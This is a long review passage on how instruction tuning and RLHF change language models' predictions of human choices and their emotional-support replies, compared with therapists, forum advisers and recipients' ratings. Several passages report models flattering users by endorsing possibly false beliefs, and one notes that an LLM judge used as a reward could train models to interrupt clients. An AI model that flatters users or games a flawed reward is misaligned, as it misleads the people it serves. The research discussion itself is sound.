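The strongest evidence that tuning makes models worse in some way comes from tests of prediction. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games. In bargaining, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum that lost value with each round. In persuasion, a seller who knew whether a product was good sent a message to a buyer, up to 20 times. In negotiation, a buyer and seller haggled over one item. In matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players chose at the same time for ten rounds, and a table set their payoffs.

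For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the game so far, then read off the probabilities it assigned to the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject". They correlated these probabilities with people's choices and recorded which model in each pair had the higher correlation. They left out comparisons in which a model put too little probability on the available choices or neither model predicted people well, leaving 235 of a possible 480. They also tested one-shot matrix games and choices between lotteries.

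| Setting | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the repeated games, the base model did better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22, a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. The size of the advantage varied by game. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median gap in correlation was 0.43 in negotiation, 0.36 in bargaining and 0.11 in the matrix games. Many of the model pairs are closely related to one another, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The prompt format doesn't explain the result, since base models still did better by about 5 to 1 when both models received plain text and when both received the chat format made for the tuned model.

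Even in the repeated games, tuned models predicted the first round better, by 61 comparisons to 32 in bargaining. From the second round on, base models led by 82 to 4. By then, people were responding to what the other player had done, for instance by retaliating. In the one-shot games, tuned models stayed closer to the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone, and people's choices were fairly close to it too. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models predict behaviour that people approve of, which makes their predictions accurate only where people behave that way.

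They base their explanation on a known result about RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the original model. In theory, the best tuned model satisfies

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a seller has lied twice, and a base model gives a 30% chance that the buyer will buy again and 70% that they will refuse. If raters prefer forgiveness by 1 unit of reward and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of buying by e², or about 7.4, and the chance of buying rises to 76%. The model now expects the buyer to forgive. This assumes that a preference about how a chatbot should reply carries over to its predictions about a buyer, which the study didn't test directly.

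Shapira and colleagues also argue that the tuned models still have the relevant knowledge, since models with general damage would not have beaten the base models on one-shot games and lotteries. This rules out general damage, but the tuned models could still have lost knowledge specific to repeated play. Changing the prompt didn't close the gap. With instructions to predict what a human would do, base models still did better in 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation, and telling the models to be selfish or emotional made little difference. The tuned models may have improved under these prompts and still lost, but the evidence that tuning only hid the ability is weaker here than for follow-up questions, which returned as soon as the models were prompted to ask them.

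### Human-like responses across psychology

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested the same idea far beyond games. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments, from spotting real English words to moral dilemmas. They gave models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families transcripts of sessions with held-out participants and measured the probability each model gave to the participant's actual responses. The score is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better.

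Base models beat their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference in average scores divided by the spread of the scores), averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. Psychologists conventionally call even 0.2 a small effect. If scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.11 means that a random score from the tuned model would be worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time.

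The gap between base and tuned models has grown with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became more human-like over the same period, so the gap could have widened without the tuned models becoming less so.

Tuned models also tend to be less random than base models, which could explain the result even if tuning didn't change which choices they rate most likely. Suppose 70% of people choose A and the rest choose B. A base model that gives A a 70% chance has an average penalty of 0.61. A tuned model that gives A a 95% chance has an average penalty of 0.93, because it gives B only a 5% chance. But both models rate A as more likely, so both predict correctly 70% of the time. Binz and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on experiments with a fixed set of choices. The tuned models were less accurate as well, so reduced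 randomness can't be the whole explanation. Tuning must also have changed some of the answers they rate most likely, as in the example of the forgiving buyer.

Further training doesn't always make a model less human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, matched people better than its base model did on tasks it had not trained on, with an average d of 0.28.

### Why an assistant need not act like the average person

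To predict people's responses well in Psych-201, a model must also predict their mistakes. If people often mistake an invented word for a real one, a model that has learned to give correct answers loses points by predicting the correct one. Reasoning and language tasks had the largest gaps, and Binz and colleagues suggest that reasoning training overwrites human biases that the base models had captured.

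*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a test of social reasoning in which people are prone to the curse of knowledge, letting what they know about an object's location affect their estimate of what somebody else believes. GPT-5 did not show this bias, so it reasoned about another mind better than people do, which made it a poorer model of human reasoning.

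Many people would answer the disappointed driver with a story about their own test, a joke or a complaint about examiners. A model that gave each of these replies its true probability would predict people very well, but it wouldn't necessarily be a good companion if it chose its own replies in the same proportions. Similarly, it may be good for an assistant to forgive a rude user even if most people wouldn't.

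Attunement does require predicting how a particular person will take a particular reply, which neither study measured. The repeated games come closest. The tuned models fell behind in those games once there was a history to consider, which is a little worrying because conversations have histories too. However, retaliating over money is very different from reacting to advice.

Poor prediction also matters when a language model plays the user, as in the tests by Gong and colleagues and Huang and colleagues. If tuning makes the simulated user more reasonable or forgiving than a real person, a clumsy reply may do less harm in the test than it would in a real conversation. Shapira and colleagues recommend base models for simulating repeated interactions.

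### Choosing what to do

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) raised the suspicion about friendly training in an early test of social judgement, *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*. They built SESI, a multiple-choice test with about 500 questions, from popular posts on a Reddit forum for relationship advice. In one example, a roommate's boyfriend has stayed for over a month and gone through the poster's belongings. The correct advice for dealing with him is to check the lease, involve the landlord and consider a lock for the bedroom door. One wrong option describes how frustrated and violated the poster may feel, which would be correct if the question were about feelings.

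The best of the 13 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 55.2%, and GPT-4 scored 54.4%. Xu and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from each model and found that, for most models, the most common fault was being "superficially friendly". For instance, when somebody had harmed the poster, models recommended tolerance no matter how serious the harm was. The researchers suspected that RLHF pushes models towards general goals, such as being helpful and harmless, and leads them to neglect the details of a situation.

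The study did not compare models before and after RLHF. Its one base model, OpenAI's Davinci, scored 0.4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because it seldom gave an answer in a usable form. Prompts that assigned personalities gave some indirect support for an effect of tuning. All six models tested this way did better when told to be disagreeable than when told to be agreeable. Mixtral, for example, scored 56% when told to be disagreeable and 51% when told to be agreeable. Telling models to show high social intelligence made them do worse. Friendliness therefore affected the answers, and a prompt could reduce it.

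But SESI took the correct answers from the forum's five most popular replies to each post. If those replies tend to be blunt, a disagreeable model will match them more often, whether or not its advice is wiser. GPT-3.5 Turbo also summarized those replies to produce the correct answers, which may have helped it outscore GPT-4.

A model that can choose the right answer from four options may still be unable to act on its social reasoning. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan and take actions that would lead others to hold particular beliefs. GPT-5 scored higher than people, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from them, and two older, smaller Claude models scored lowest. Tuned models can therefore act on their social reasoning, at least when the task sets a clear goal. The driver's message doesn't set one, and a model could use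 its skill at changing beliefs to write a manipulative reply as well as an attuned one.

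## Chatbots compared with human counsellors and advisers

There is no single correct reply to the driver who failed again, so researchers often label what chatbots and people do in the same situation and count the differences. The result depends heavily on which people they choose. Chatbots give more advice than counsellors, but their replies seem cautious compared with those of the most popular commenters on a relationship forum.

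### BOLT and motivational interviewing

Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, introduced BOLT, a method for labelling what a chatbot does when asked to act as a therapist. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now old models. For comparison, they used 259 transcripts of motivational interviewing sessions from public videos. In this style of counselling, the counsellor asks open questions and reflects back what the client says, to draw out the client's own reasons for changing a habit such as drinking. Other researchers had already rated 155 of the sessions as high quality and 104 as low quality.

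The models replied in two settings. In one, a model read a session up to some point and wrote the therapist's next reply. In the other, it talked for up to 20 turns with a simulated client, which GPT-4 played after reading a transcript of the original client. A classifier based on GPT-4 then marked which of 13 techniques each reply contained. These are the shares of replies with five of them:

| Technique | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B | High-quality sessions | Low-quality sessions |
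|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | 57.8% | 49.2% | 45.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% | 30.5% |
| Normalising | 45.5% | 36.9% | 19.3% | 24.9% | 17.8% | 23.2% |
| Questions about experiences | 29.8% | 29.9% | 48.2% | 40.7% | 48.9% | 39.1% |
| Questions about emotions | 2.2% | 1.7% | 8.9% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Reflections on strengths | 39.1% | 32.1% | 24.0% | 21.9% | 12.8% | 6.2% |

GPT-4 offered problem-solving 31.9 percentage points more often than the average therapist, whose rate of 25.9% is midway between the rates in high- and low-quality sessions. GPT-4 did this in 44.2% of replies in the original sessions and 61.5% of replies to simulated clients, and the simulated conversations make up about four-fifths of its pooled figure. But 44.2% is still well above the therapists' rate in low-quality sessions, and GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama gave more advice in the original sessions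 than in the simulated ones. The simulated clients therefore can't have caused the whole gap.

Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models often resemble low-quality therapists. On several techniques, though, GPT-4 was more extreme than human therapists in either good or bad sessions. It gave more advice than the therapists in bad sessions, and it reflected on clients' strengths three times as often as those in good ones. Length may be part of the reason, since a long reply has room for more techniques, but it cannot explain why the two GPT models asked fewer questions. The larger Llama asked about experiences as often as good therapists did, so not all tuned models had this shortage.

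Normalising covers sympathy, reassurance and phrases such as "it's perfectly normal to feel overwhelmed". Therapists used it more in the low-quality sessions. A test that gave credit for every warm phrase would have ranked both GPT-4 and the bad therapists above the good ones.

The labels are fairly rough, since the classifier's macro-F1 was 57.7%, compared with 14.1% for random labels. A technique's F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most of its uses and seldom reports it wrongly, and macro-F1 averages the scores of all 13 techniques. Random errors would mostly make the differences between models and people look smaller, but the classifier could also be better at spotting advice in a chatbot's tidy prose than in transcribed speech. The advice finding has some independent support, because a word count based on a standard dictionary also showed more language about goals and plans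 in the models' replies.

The human sessions have limitations too. The collection includes training demonstrations and role-plays, so some of the bad sessions may be bad on purpose. Motivational interviewing also discourages counsellors from pushing solutions, whereas problem-solving is part of other therapies. Chiu and colleagues found similar results on a second collection with several kinds of therapy, but that collection had no quality ratings of its own.

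The study calls RLHF "a likely, plausible reason" for the models' frequent problem-solving, because it trains them to help users with tasks and rewards the next reply instead of the long-term result. This is a conjecture, since the study didn't test any base models. The habit could equally have come from web text full of advice, or from the instruction to act as a professional therapist.

GPT-4 gave advice by default, but a one-sentence instruction could change this. When it was told to focus less on solutions, problem-solving fell from 47.6% to 26.5% of its replies, about the human average. GPT-3.5 hardly reduced its problem-solving (40.1% to 39.2%). When GPT-4 was told to ask more about experiences, such questions rose from 29.9% to 57.0%, more than in good sessions.

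### Talking about feelings without exploring them

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to capture the client's point of view in *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*. They built simulated clients from 300 counselling transcripts, partly from the same collection, and had these clients talk with "therapists" run on Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each client then filled in questionnaires about the session.

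The model therapists used emotion words 1.27 to 2.16 times as often as human therapists. They overused openings such as "It is understandable" and "That is really tough". Human therapists, especially in the good sessions, did more to help clients explore anxiety and other negative feelings, and said "what" and "if" more often. The models' replies averaged 49 to 83 words, compared with 25 for therapists in the good sessions. For example, if a client has failed another driving test, a therapist who says that it must be really tough acknowledges the feeling, but one who asks what went through the client's mind when the examiner spoke invites them to talk about it.

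The evidence on exploration comes mainly from word counts, which can't show whether a particular question was good. The simulated clients rated their relationship with the models about as highly as their relationship with human therapists, though they found the sessions less smooth and positive than the best human ones. They may have been too easy to please, because they reproduced the original clients' problems and symptoms well but their resistance to the therapist less faithfully. A stock phrase might have irritated a real client more.

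Wang and colleagues also report that AI therapists run on the same model sounded more like one another than like humans. They compared the therapists' use of common words such as pronouns and prepositions. AI therapists run on the same model scored between 0.83 and 0.88 with one another. Human therapists in the good sessions scored 0.87, so the models were no more uniform than good therapists by this measure.

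In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) wrote two scripts, one about a relationship and one about depression and social anxiety that leads to suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists and seven chatbots answered the same scripted messages, and two people coded the answers by hand. On average, the chatbots made 7.4 suggestions, compared with 3.0 from the therapists, and asked for concrete details 3.4 times, compared with 6.6. The chatbots also reassured and affirmed more, but both groups named the person's emotions equally often.

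The chatbots, however, wrote about 1,415 words each, compared with about 393 for the therapists. Chatbots made roughly 5 suggestions per 1,000 words and therapists 8, so the chatbots gave more advice in total but less relative to length. Chatbots asked for details less often than therapists both in total and per 1,000 words (about 2 requests compared with 17). As in BOLT, length could account for much of the extra advice but not for the smaller number of questions.

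### Newer models with better instructions

Language models can counsel much better when given a detailed prompt. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) refined their instructions until the models followed motivational interviewing well, then had ten models write the therapist's replies for 96 constructed sessions. Two clinicians scored the replies with a standard coding system, without being told who had written them. All ten models showed fair or good overall competence, and none did anything the method forbids, such as confronting clients.

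The three best models then wrote replies for 34 real sessions between patients and an addiction psychiatrist. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7, even though the ranking penalised long replies. The models offered at least 2.8 reflections per question, compared with the psychiatrist's 1.2. This is strong evidence that tuned models can do this kind of listening. The earlier pattern of offering solutions first seems to disappear when models are given good instructions.

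The models still wrote far more than the psychiatrist, whose median reply was 7 words, compared with 27 for Gemini and about 45 for the other two models. The clients' lines were fixed in advance, so the study cannot show whether a 45-word reflection would have interrupted a client who was about to continue.

Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, gave GPT-4o mini a prompt that explained motivational interviewing and compared its replies with 3,706 therapist turns from good sessions in the collection that BOLT used. Where the two differed most, therapists tended to ask a direct follow-up question or deal with practical matters, such as closing the session, while the model often began with empathic statements and reflection. With this prompt, the model overdid sympathy, and its replies were much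 longer than the therapists'.

### When a few words are enough

Sometimes a counsellor says only "I see" or "that sounds difficult" and lets the client go on. Qi (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied such minimal responses in seven collections of counselling dialogues. They made up about 21% of counsellors' turns in transcripts of face-to-face English sessions, and 4–5% in two collections of text chats in Chinese and Japanese. In four collections written by language models, 74 of about 911,000 counsellor turns were minimal responses.

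Qi then selected 883 moments at which a human counsellor had given a minimal response and asked models to write the next reply. GPT-5.4 never gave a minimal response in Chinese or Japanese when the prompt only asked for the counsellor's reply. When the prompt told it to prefer one while the client was still expressing emotions or experiences, it gave one 97% of the time in Chinese and 82% in Japanese. Llama 3 8B, tested in English, went from 0% to 95%, so the models can write minimal responses but don't do so by default.

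Qi concludes that models struggle to tell when a minimal response is appropriate. The results are consistent with this but don't measure it well, because every test case called for a minimal response. A model that answered "I see" to everything would have scored 100%. Testing judgement would also require giving the same instructed model cases that call for a full answer, such as the driver who asks what to practise before Thursday. Those cases would show whether the instruction had improved the model's timing or just made it terse. The earlier work on grounding acts found that an instruction to ask more follow-up questions mostly increased their number.

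Training data can greatly change how often a model gives minimal responses. A Japanese version of Llama 3.1 gave them in 3% of cases without special instructions. After Qi fine-tuned it on conversations in which trained counsellors played both roles, leaving out every conversation that contained a test case, the rate rose to 83%. A Chinese model trained on human counselling reached only 13%, and two others trained on synthetic counselling data scored 0% and 0.4%. The effect of further training on reply length therefore depends on whether the examples include a counsellor who says very little.

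Scores from LLM judges may discourage developers from adding such examples. Qi had two models score the replies with an existing test of counselling quality, which rewards comprehensiveness and professionalism. GPT-5.4's average score in Chinese fell from 2.23 to 0.41 when it switched to minimal responses, and the human counsellors' replies scored only 0.46. Yet the same judges rated GPT-5.4's minimal responses much less likely to interrupt the client, at 0.10 out of 5 compared with 3.62 before. A developer who used the quality score as a reward would therefore train the model to interrupt clients.

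### Compared with online advisers

Popular commenters on Reddit's relationship advice forum behave very differently from counsellors. van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, gave 11,565 posts from the forum to four small, cheap models without any instructions, and compared their replies with the top-voted comments. Lists of words and phrases served as measures:

| Measure | Top comments | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | DeepSeek | Ministral 8B | GPT-4.1 nano |
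|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of confident words among confident and hedging words | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Share of "leave" words among "leave" and "stay" words | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Therapy terms per 1,000 tokens | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Ratio of permission to act to validation | 5:1 | 0.3:1 | 0.4:1 | 0.2:1 | 0.2:1 |

The models used terms such as "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often as the commenters, but drew weaker conclusions. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling, told her she didn't need his permission to live her life and advised her to plan her exit. GPT-4.1 nano called her frustration understandable and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

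A failure to recognise harm doesn't explain the difference. In a separate task, all four models classified 891 of the posts as involving some kind of harm. On those posts, the models' average share of "leave" words was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the top comments. This resembles the gap between having social reasoning and using it, although leaving is not always the right answer.

Van Nuenen goes further and argues that the models have a ceiling on how directive they will be, however clear the case. The main evidence comes from 153 posts where at least 70% of the commenters used words about leaving. The top comments on these posts scored 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57. But the posts were selected because people had recommended leaving, which partly explains the high human score. The models scored lower throughout, but they did respond to the clearer cases. Their average rose by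 roughly half, from about 0.30 over all posts to 0.46, and the top comments' score also rose by half.

The same caution applies to therapy language, such as "boundaries", "healing" and "self-worth". Van Nuenen reports that commenters used it selectively while the models spread it evenly over topics. This is based on the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which was 0.99 for commenters and 0.39 for the models. A higher mean lowers this figure even if the standard deviation stays the same. If the averages over topics are close to those in the table, the standard deviation was about 2.4 terms per 1,000 tokens for commenters and 2.9 for the models. The models' use of therapy language therefore varied about as much in absolute terms, but around a much higher average. When someone asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more, the top comment proposed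 a 60/40 split, while a model talked about honouring one's boundaries around financial security.

Asking the models to reply like a commenter on the forum closed 48% of the gap in hedging and 38% of the gap in recommendations to leave, but it widened the gap in permission to act by 77%. DeepSeek could produce the forum's blunt style, but GPT-4.1 nano kept hedging. So at least some of the caution is a default, though the small models may also be less able to change their style.

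The forum's blunt advice is not necessarily good advice. Its votes reward certainty, and commenters hear only one side of the story and can't check whether the person has the money to leave or would be safe. Van Nuenen does not treat the forum as a standard that models should meet. The study included no base models, so it cannot separate the effect of safety training from that of ordinary assistant training or of averaging over many kinds of advice on the web.

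### Too much advice and too little

The findings about counsellors and commenters conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measure different things. BOLT counts whether a reply offers a solution, while van Nuenen measures how firmly it tells somebody to take a particular step. A reply that suggests journalling, an honest talk and perhaps a therapist would count as problem-solving in the first study and as weak direction in the second. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) also found hedging in a comparison with professionals, with all three models it tested using more hedge words in their answers than therapists did.

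The format also matters, because a counsellor in a session can hold back advice until later, but somebody who answers a post may get only one chance. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, 89% of replies from people with a background in psychology contained advice, compared with 89–99% of the models' replies, a much smaller gap than in BOLT. Models can still differ from humans in written replies, however. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), participants read replies to people who had suffered verbal harassment and rated how strongly each was oriented towards action. The models averaged 5.22, compared with 3.61 for human experts and 3.67 for non-experts.

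A fixed style that does not adapt to the person's need could explain the whole pattern. Suppose a chatbot gives mild, hedged tips in 60% of its replies to people who failed a driving test, whatever they write, and a good listener gives tips to 20% of those who only describe a feeling and 95% of those who ask what to practise. The chatbot then gives tips 40 percentage points too often to the first group and 35 too rarely to the second, although it treats both groups the same way.

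If this is right, validation and other safe elements should appear in nearly every conversation. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a trial of a model designed for emotional support, validation appeared in 97% of six-turn stretches of conversation, while no other technique appeared in more than 52%. Many of those users may have wanted validation, though, and the trial had no human supporters for comparison.

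A fixed style should also make chatbots vary less than people from one setting to another. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that the mix of tactics in a model family hardly changed between their two studies, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.89, compared with 0.37 for people. But the people in the first study were paid writers, and those in the second were volunteers on Reddit, 68% of whom talked about their own experiences. The models answered much the same kind of post in both studies, so there was no reason to expect their tactics to change.

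The models in van Nuenen's study recommended leaving more often when the case was clearer. In BOLT, GPT-4 offered problem-solving in 41% of replies to clients who talked about changing an unhealthy habit, compared with 58% overall. Both results fit the explanation that chatbots adjust to what a person needs, but less than a good listener would. The strict version of that explanation, in which chatbots don't adjust at all, is wrong.

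Caution could produce a similar pattern. A developer who worries about harm might train a model to offer plenty of harmless suggestions and avoid drastic ones. That model would give too much advice for a counsellor and too little for a forum that tells people to leave, even if it understood what each person needed. The two explanations predict different answers when little is at stake. If the driver asks, "Should I practise roundabouts or parking first?", a cautious model can simply say roundabouts, but one with a fixed style would still start by validating the stress of a retest. The therapy language in the answer about rent fits the fixed-style explanation better, though it is only one example.

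A better test would use pairs of messages that differ only in what the writer needs. Chatbots, their base models and people would reply to the same pairs, and researchers would compare how much each group's replies change between the two messages.

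## What recipients prefer, and what happened when ChatGPT was tuned to user ratings

The driver who failed again may not want what a counsellor would offer. If people feel as well supported by five tips as by a question about what happened, they lose little when training favours informative replies. In most experiments that compared them, readers liked chatbots' replies at least as much as people's. But people can like a reply that does them no good, and OpenAI ran into this problem in 2025 after training ChatGPT partly on user ratings.

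### The same conversations, answered by people and models

In most of the earlier comparisons, chatbots wrote far more than counsellors, so style was hard to separate from length. *HEART* (2026), a test from the healthcare AI company Hippocratic AI and three universities, limited both to one to three sentences. The researchers took 280 conversations between a person in distress and a supporter with brief training, and stopped each at a difficult moment. Three people from a pool of 12, and a range of models, then wrote the supporter's next reply. Human raters, who had no scoring guide and didn't know who had written what, preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's reply about 57% of the time.

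Across 15 models, the rating for support rose with an index of general ability that covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with a correlation of 0.70. If making models better at tasks regularly made them worse at support, we would expect a negative correlation. With so few models, though, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9, and much of the result comes from three of Meta's Llama models, which scored low on both measures. Without them, the correlation in the published scores is about 0.41. Models with equal general ability can also differ a lot in support. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the same index score, but based on their support ratings, o3's reply would win about two in three comparisons with Gemini's.

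These ratings may not reflect human judgement alone, because *HEART* attributes them to human annotators in one passage and to model-based evaluation in another. LLM judges agreed with people on 78.7% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another. When the LLM judges disagreed with people, they tended to favour warm but generic replies. Hippocratic AI's own model ranked second.

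The models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people spread their replies more evenly over 15 strategies. This may not mean the models' warmth is formulaic, because they had been prompted to acknowledge feelings. The human figures also pool a dozen writers, who would vary more than a single model even if each followed a formula.

Another 20 conversations tested how supporters respond to people who resist help. A language model rewrote the distressed person's messages to make them hostile, either from the start or as the conversation went on. Human supporters more often named the tension or set a boundary, while the models kept reassuring and suggesting solutions. If the driver answered reply B with "Don't give me the therapy voice", more sympathy would probably make things worse. Models that had beaten the average person in ordinary conversations only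 matched people in these. The researchers call this part exploratory, and 20 conversations are too few to show that the models had lost their advantage. A tie would be unsurprising even if models would win 57% of such conversations in the long run, because the standard error for a sample of 20 is about 11 percentage points.

### Practical steps and validation

In July 2026, researchers at Manchester and Durham published results that seem to favour reply A, the five tips. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies with 1,233 people, which compared messages from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with messages from people. The messages all responded to everyday scenarios, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. When the scenario involved anger or fear, participants found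 the chatbots' messages more supportive and felt better after them. For sadness, messages from chatbots and people worked equally well. Specific, usable suggestions improved how participants felt whether a person or a chatbot made them, but adding or removing an acknowledgement of the person's feelings made no difference to how helpful the messages were.

*A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, apparently a preprint of the same research, tested validation with 196 participants and practical suggestions with 188. Practical suggestions explained why chatbots' messages improved people's feelings more, but validation did not. In the preprint's first version, how supportive people found a message predicted their improvement, but validation did not. The preprint reported a general advantage for chatbots, while the published results show one only for anger and fear.

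The researchers added validation to messages or removed it, which shows how much a sentence of acknowledgement contributes to a message that may already contain other help. Because this does not show how people would respond to a message that only acknowledged their feelings, it does not establish that validation alone does nothing. In its announcement under the same title (2026), Durham University is slightly more cautious than Manchester, saying that validation made no difference to how helpful people perceived the messages to be.

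The researchers call what worked "actionable support", a term that covers dealing with the feeling itself as well as fixing the problem. Their examples include breathing techniques and step-by-step ways to see a situation differently. Reply A offers only driving practice and sleep. A message about how to calm down before reading the examiner's notes would be both actionable and attuned. Reply B would be at a disadvantage in any test of single messages. The results weaken the premise that people lose something whenever a reply is informative, but they provide much less evidence about whether a conversation should begin with advice.

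*Managing Anger* (2026) found validation more useful. In that study, an AI helped people reappraise whatever had made them angry. Validating their emotions made the AI seem more supportive and more expert, which improved the outcome. Both findings could be right. Asking an angry person to see things differently can sound like taking the other side, so acknowledging their feelings first may matter more than it does before a breathing exercise.

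A reply can be both practical and validating. In *Empathy on Demand*, the models' replies to people who had suffered verbal harassment seemed much more oriented towards action than human replies, and 431 participants also rated them higher for validation. The models averaged 5.25, compared with 4.38 for non-experts and 4.07 for experts. Extra validation may only help up to a point, though. In *What Makes an LLM Response Read as Empathic?*, training models to reflect feelings more explicitly raised their scores on automatic measures, but human raters did not reliably prefer the new replies.

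### Compassion and the label "AI"

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 556 people. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from five online participants whom the researchers had picked from ten for their compassionate writing. In the last two, they came from five crisis line volunteers.

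Participants rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate in all four experiments, especially after bad experiences. The second and third experiments also tested the effect of a label. Half of the participants knew which reply came from AI, and the other half did not:

| Human writers | AI's lead in compassion (5-point scale), unlabelled → labelled | Share of choices for AI, unlabelled → labelled |
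|---|---|---|
| Selected online participants | 0.65 → 0.27 | 68% → 57% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 → 0.38 | 74% → 62% |

The label removed more than half of the lead in compassion but did not reverse it. The crisis-line volunteers may have been at a disadvantage because they are trained for telephone calls, where much of the skill is in listening and tone of voice. The raters were also judging replies addressed to someone else.

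The label matters to recipients as well. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people received replies about their own situations. AI replies made them feel more heard, but an "AI" label made them feel less heard, and with accurate labels, AI and human replies made them feel about equally heard. Labels also affect how people rate medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice with a human label as more empathic than advice labelled "AI" (d = 0.27), and the label "human + AI" lowered the ratings by about as much.

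People who use ChatGPT know that they are talking to a machine, so blind ratings probably overstate how cared for they feel. They may also prefer to talk to a person. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined themselves in situations such as a father's sudden death, then chose between two decks of replies, marked "HUMAN" and "AI". They chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time in three studies, but they rated the replies they got from the AI deck higher and thought that more effort had gone into them.

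The size of that advantage varied with who wrote the human replies. When undergraduate research assistants wrote them, AI replies were rated 0.83 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale. When Wenger and colleagues used the selected and crisis-line replies from the earlier experiments, the difference fell to 0.18 points. Half of the situations in that study were happy ones, where AI's advantage tends to be smaller, so better human replies may explain only part of the drop. In a fourth study, 148 people described real events from their lives and later received a reply from the source they had chosen, human or AI. *Do people want empathy from AI?*, a summary by the researchers, reports that people again tended to choose humans but gave AI higher ratings.

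### Liking a reply and benefiting from it

Suppose the driver had written, "Failed again. The examiner had it in for me." A reply could soothe ("That's a rotten way to end the day"), reframe ("The marking sheet might show which faults cost you the test") or endorse ("Sounds like he'd made up his mind before you started"). Endorsing may feel the most loyal, but it makes the driver more confident in a belief that could be false.

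Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured these three kinds of support in about 9,000 replies from GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts. The model answered each post once by default, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges scored the replies on nine behaviours, which formed the three groups. The table shows the change from the default, in standard deviations:

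| Role | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

A single sentence about the model's role therefore made it more soothing in both cases, but it became more likely to agree with the user in one case and less likely in the other. Warmth and agreement can change independently, so a developer can make a chatbot kinder without making it more sycophantic.

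The model also responded to what people seemed to want. Its replies to posts from venting forums were 0.58 standard deviations more soothing than its replies to posts from advice forums, even though the researchers excluded posts containing the words "vent" or "advice". This is further evidence against the strict view that chatbots use one fixed style for everybody. But the replies to venting posts were also 0.31 standard deviations more endorsing, and most of that difference remained after the researchers controlled for topic, conflict, negative feeling and length.

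They then showed 94 people a post with its three replies. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average helpfulness ratings were 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. In 30 cases, two clinically trained raters both saw a form of endorsement in a reply, but a majority of the ordinary raters noticed it in only 18 of them. The trained raters also often disagreed with each other about endorsement (kappa of 0.40), though less so about soothing (0.80).

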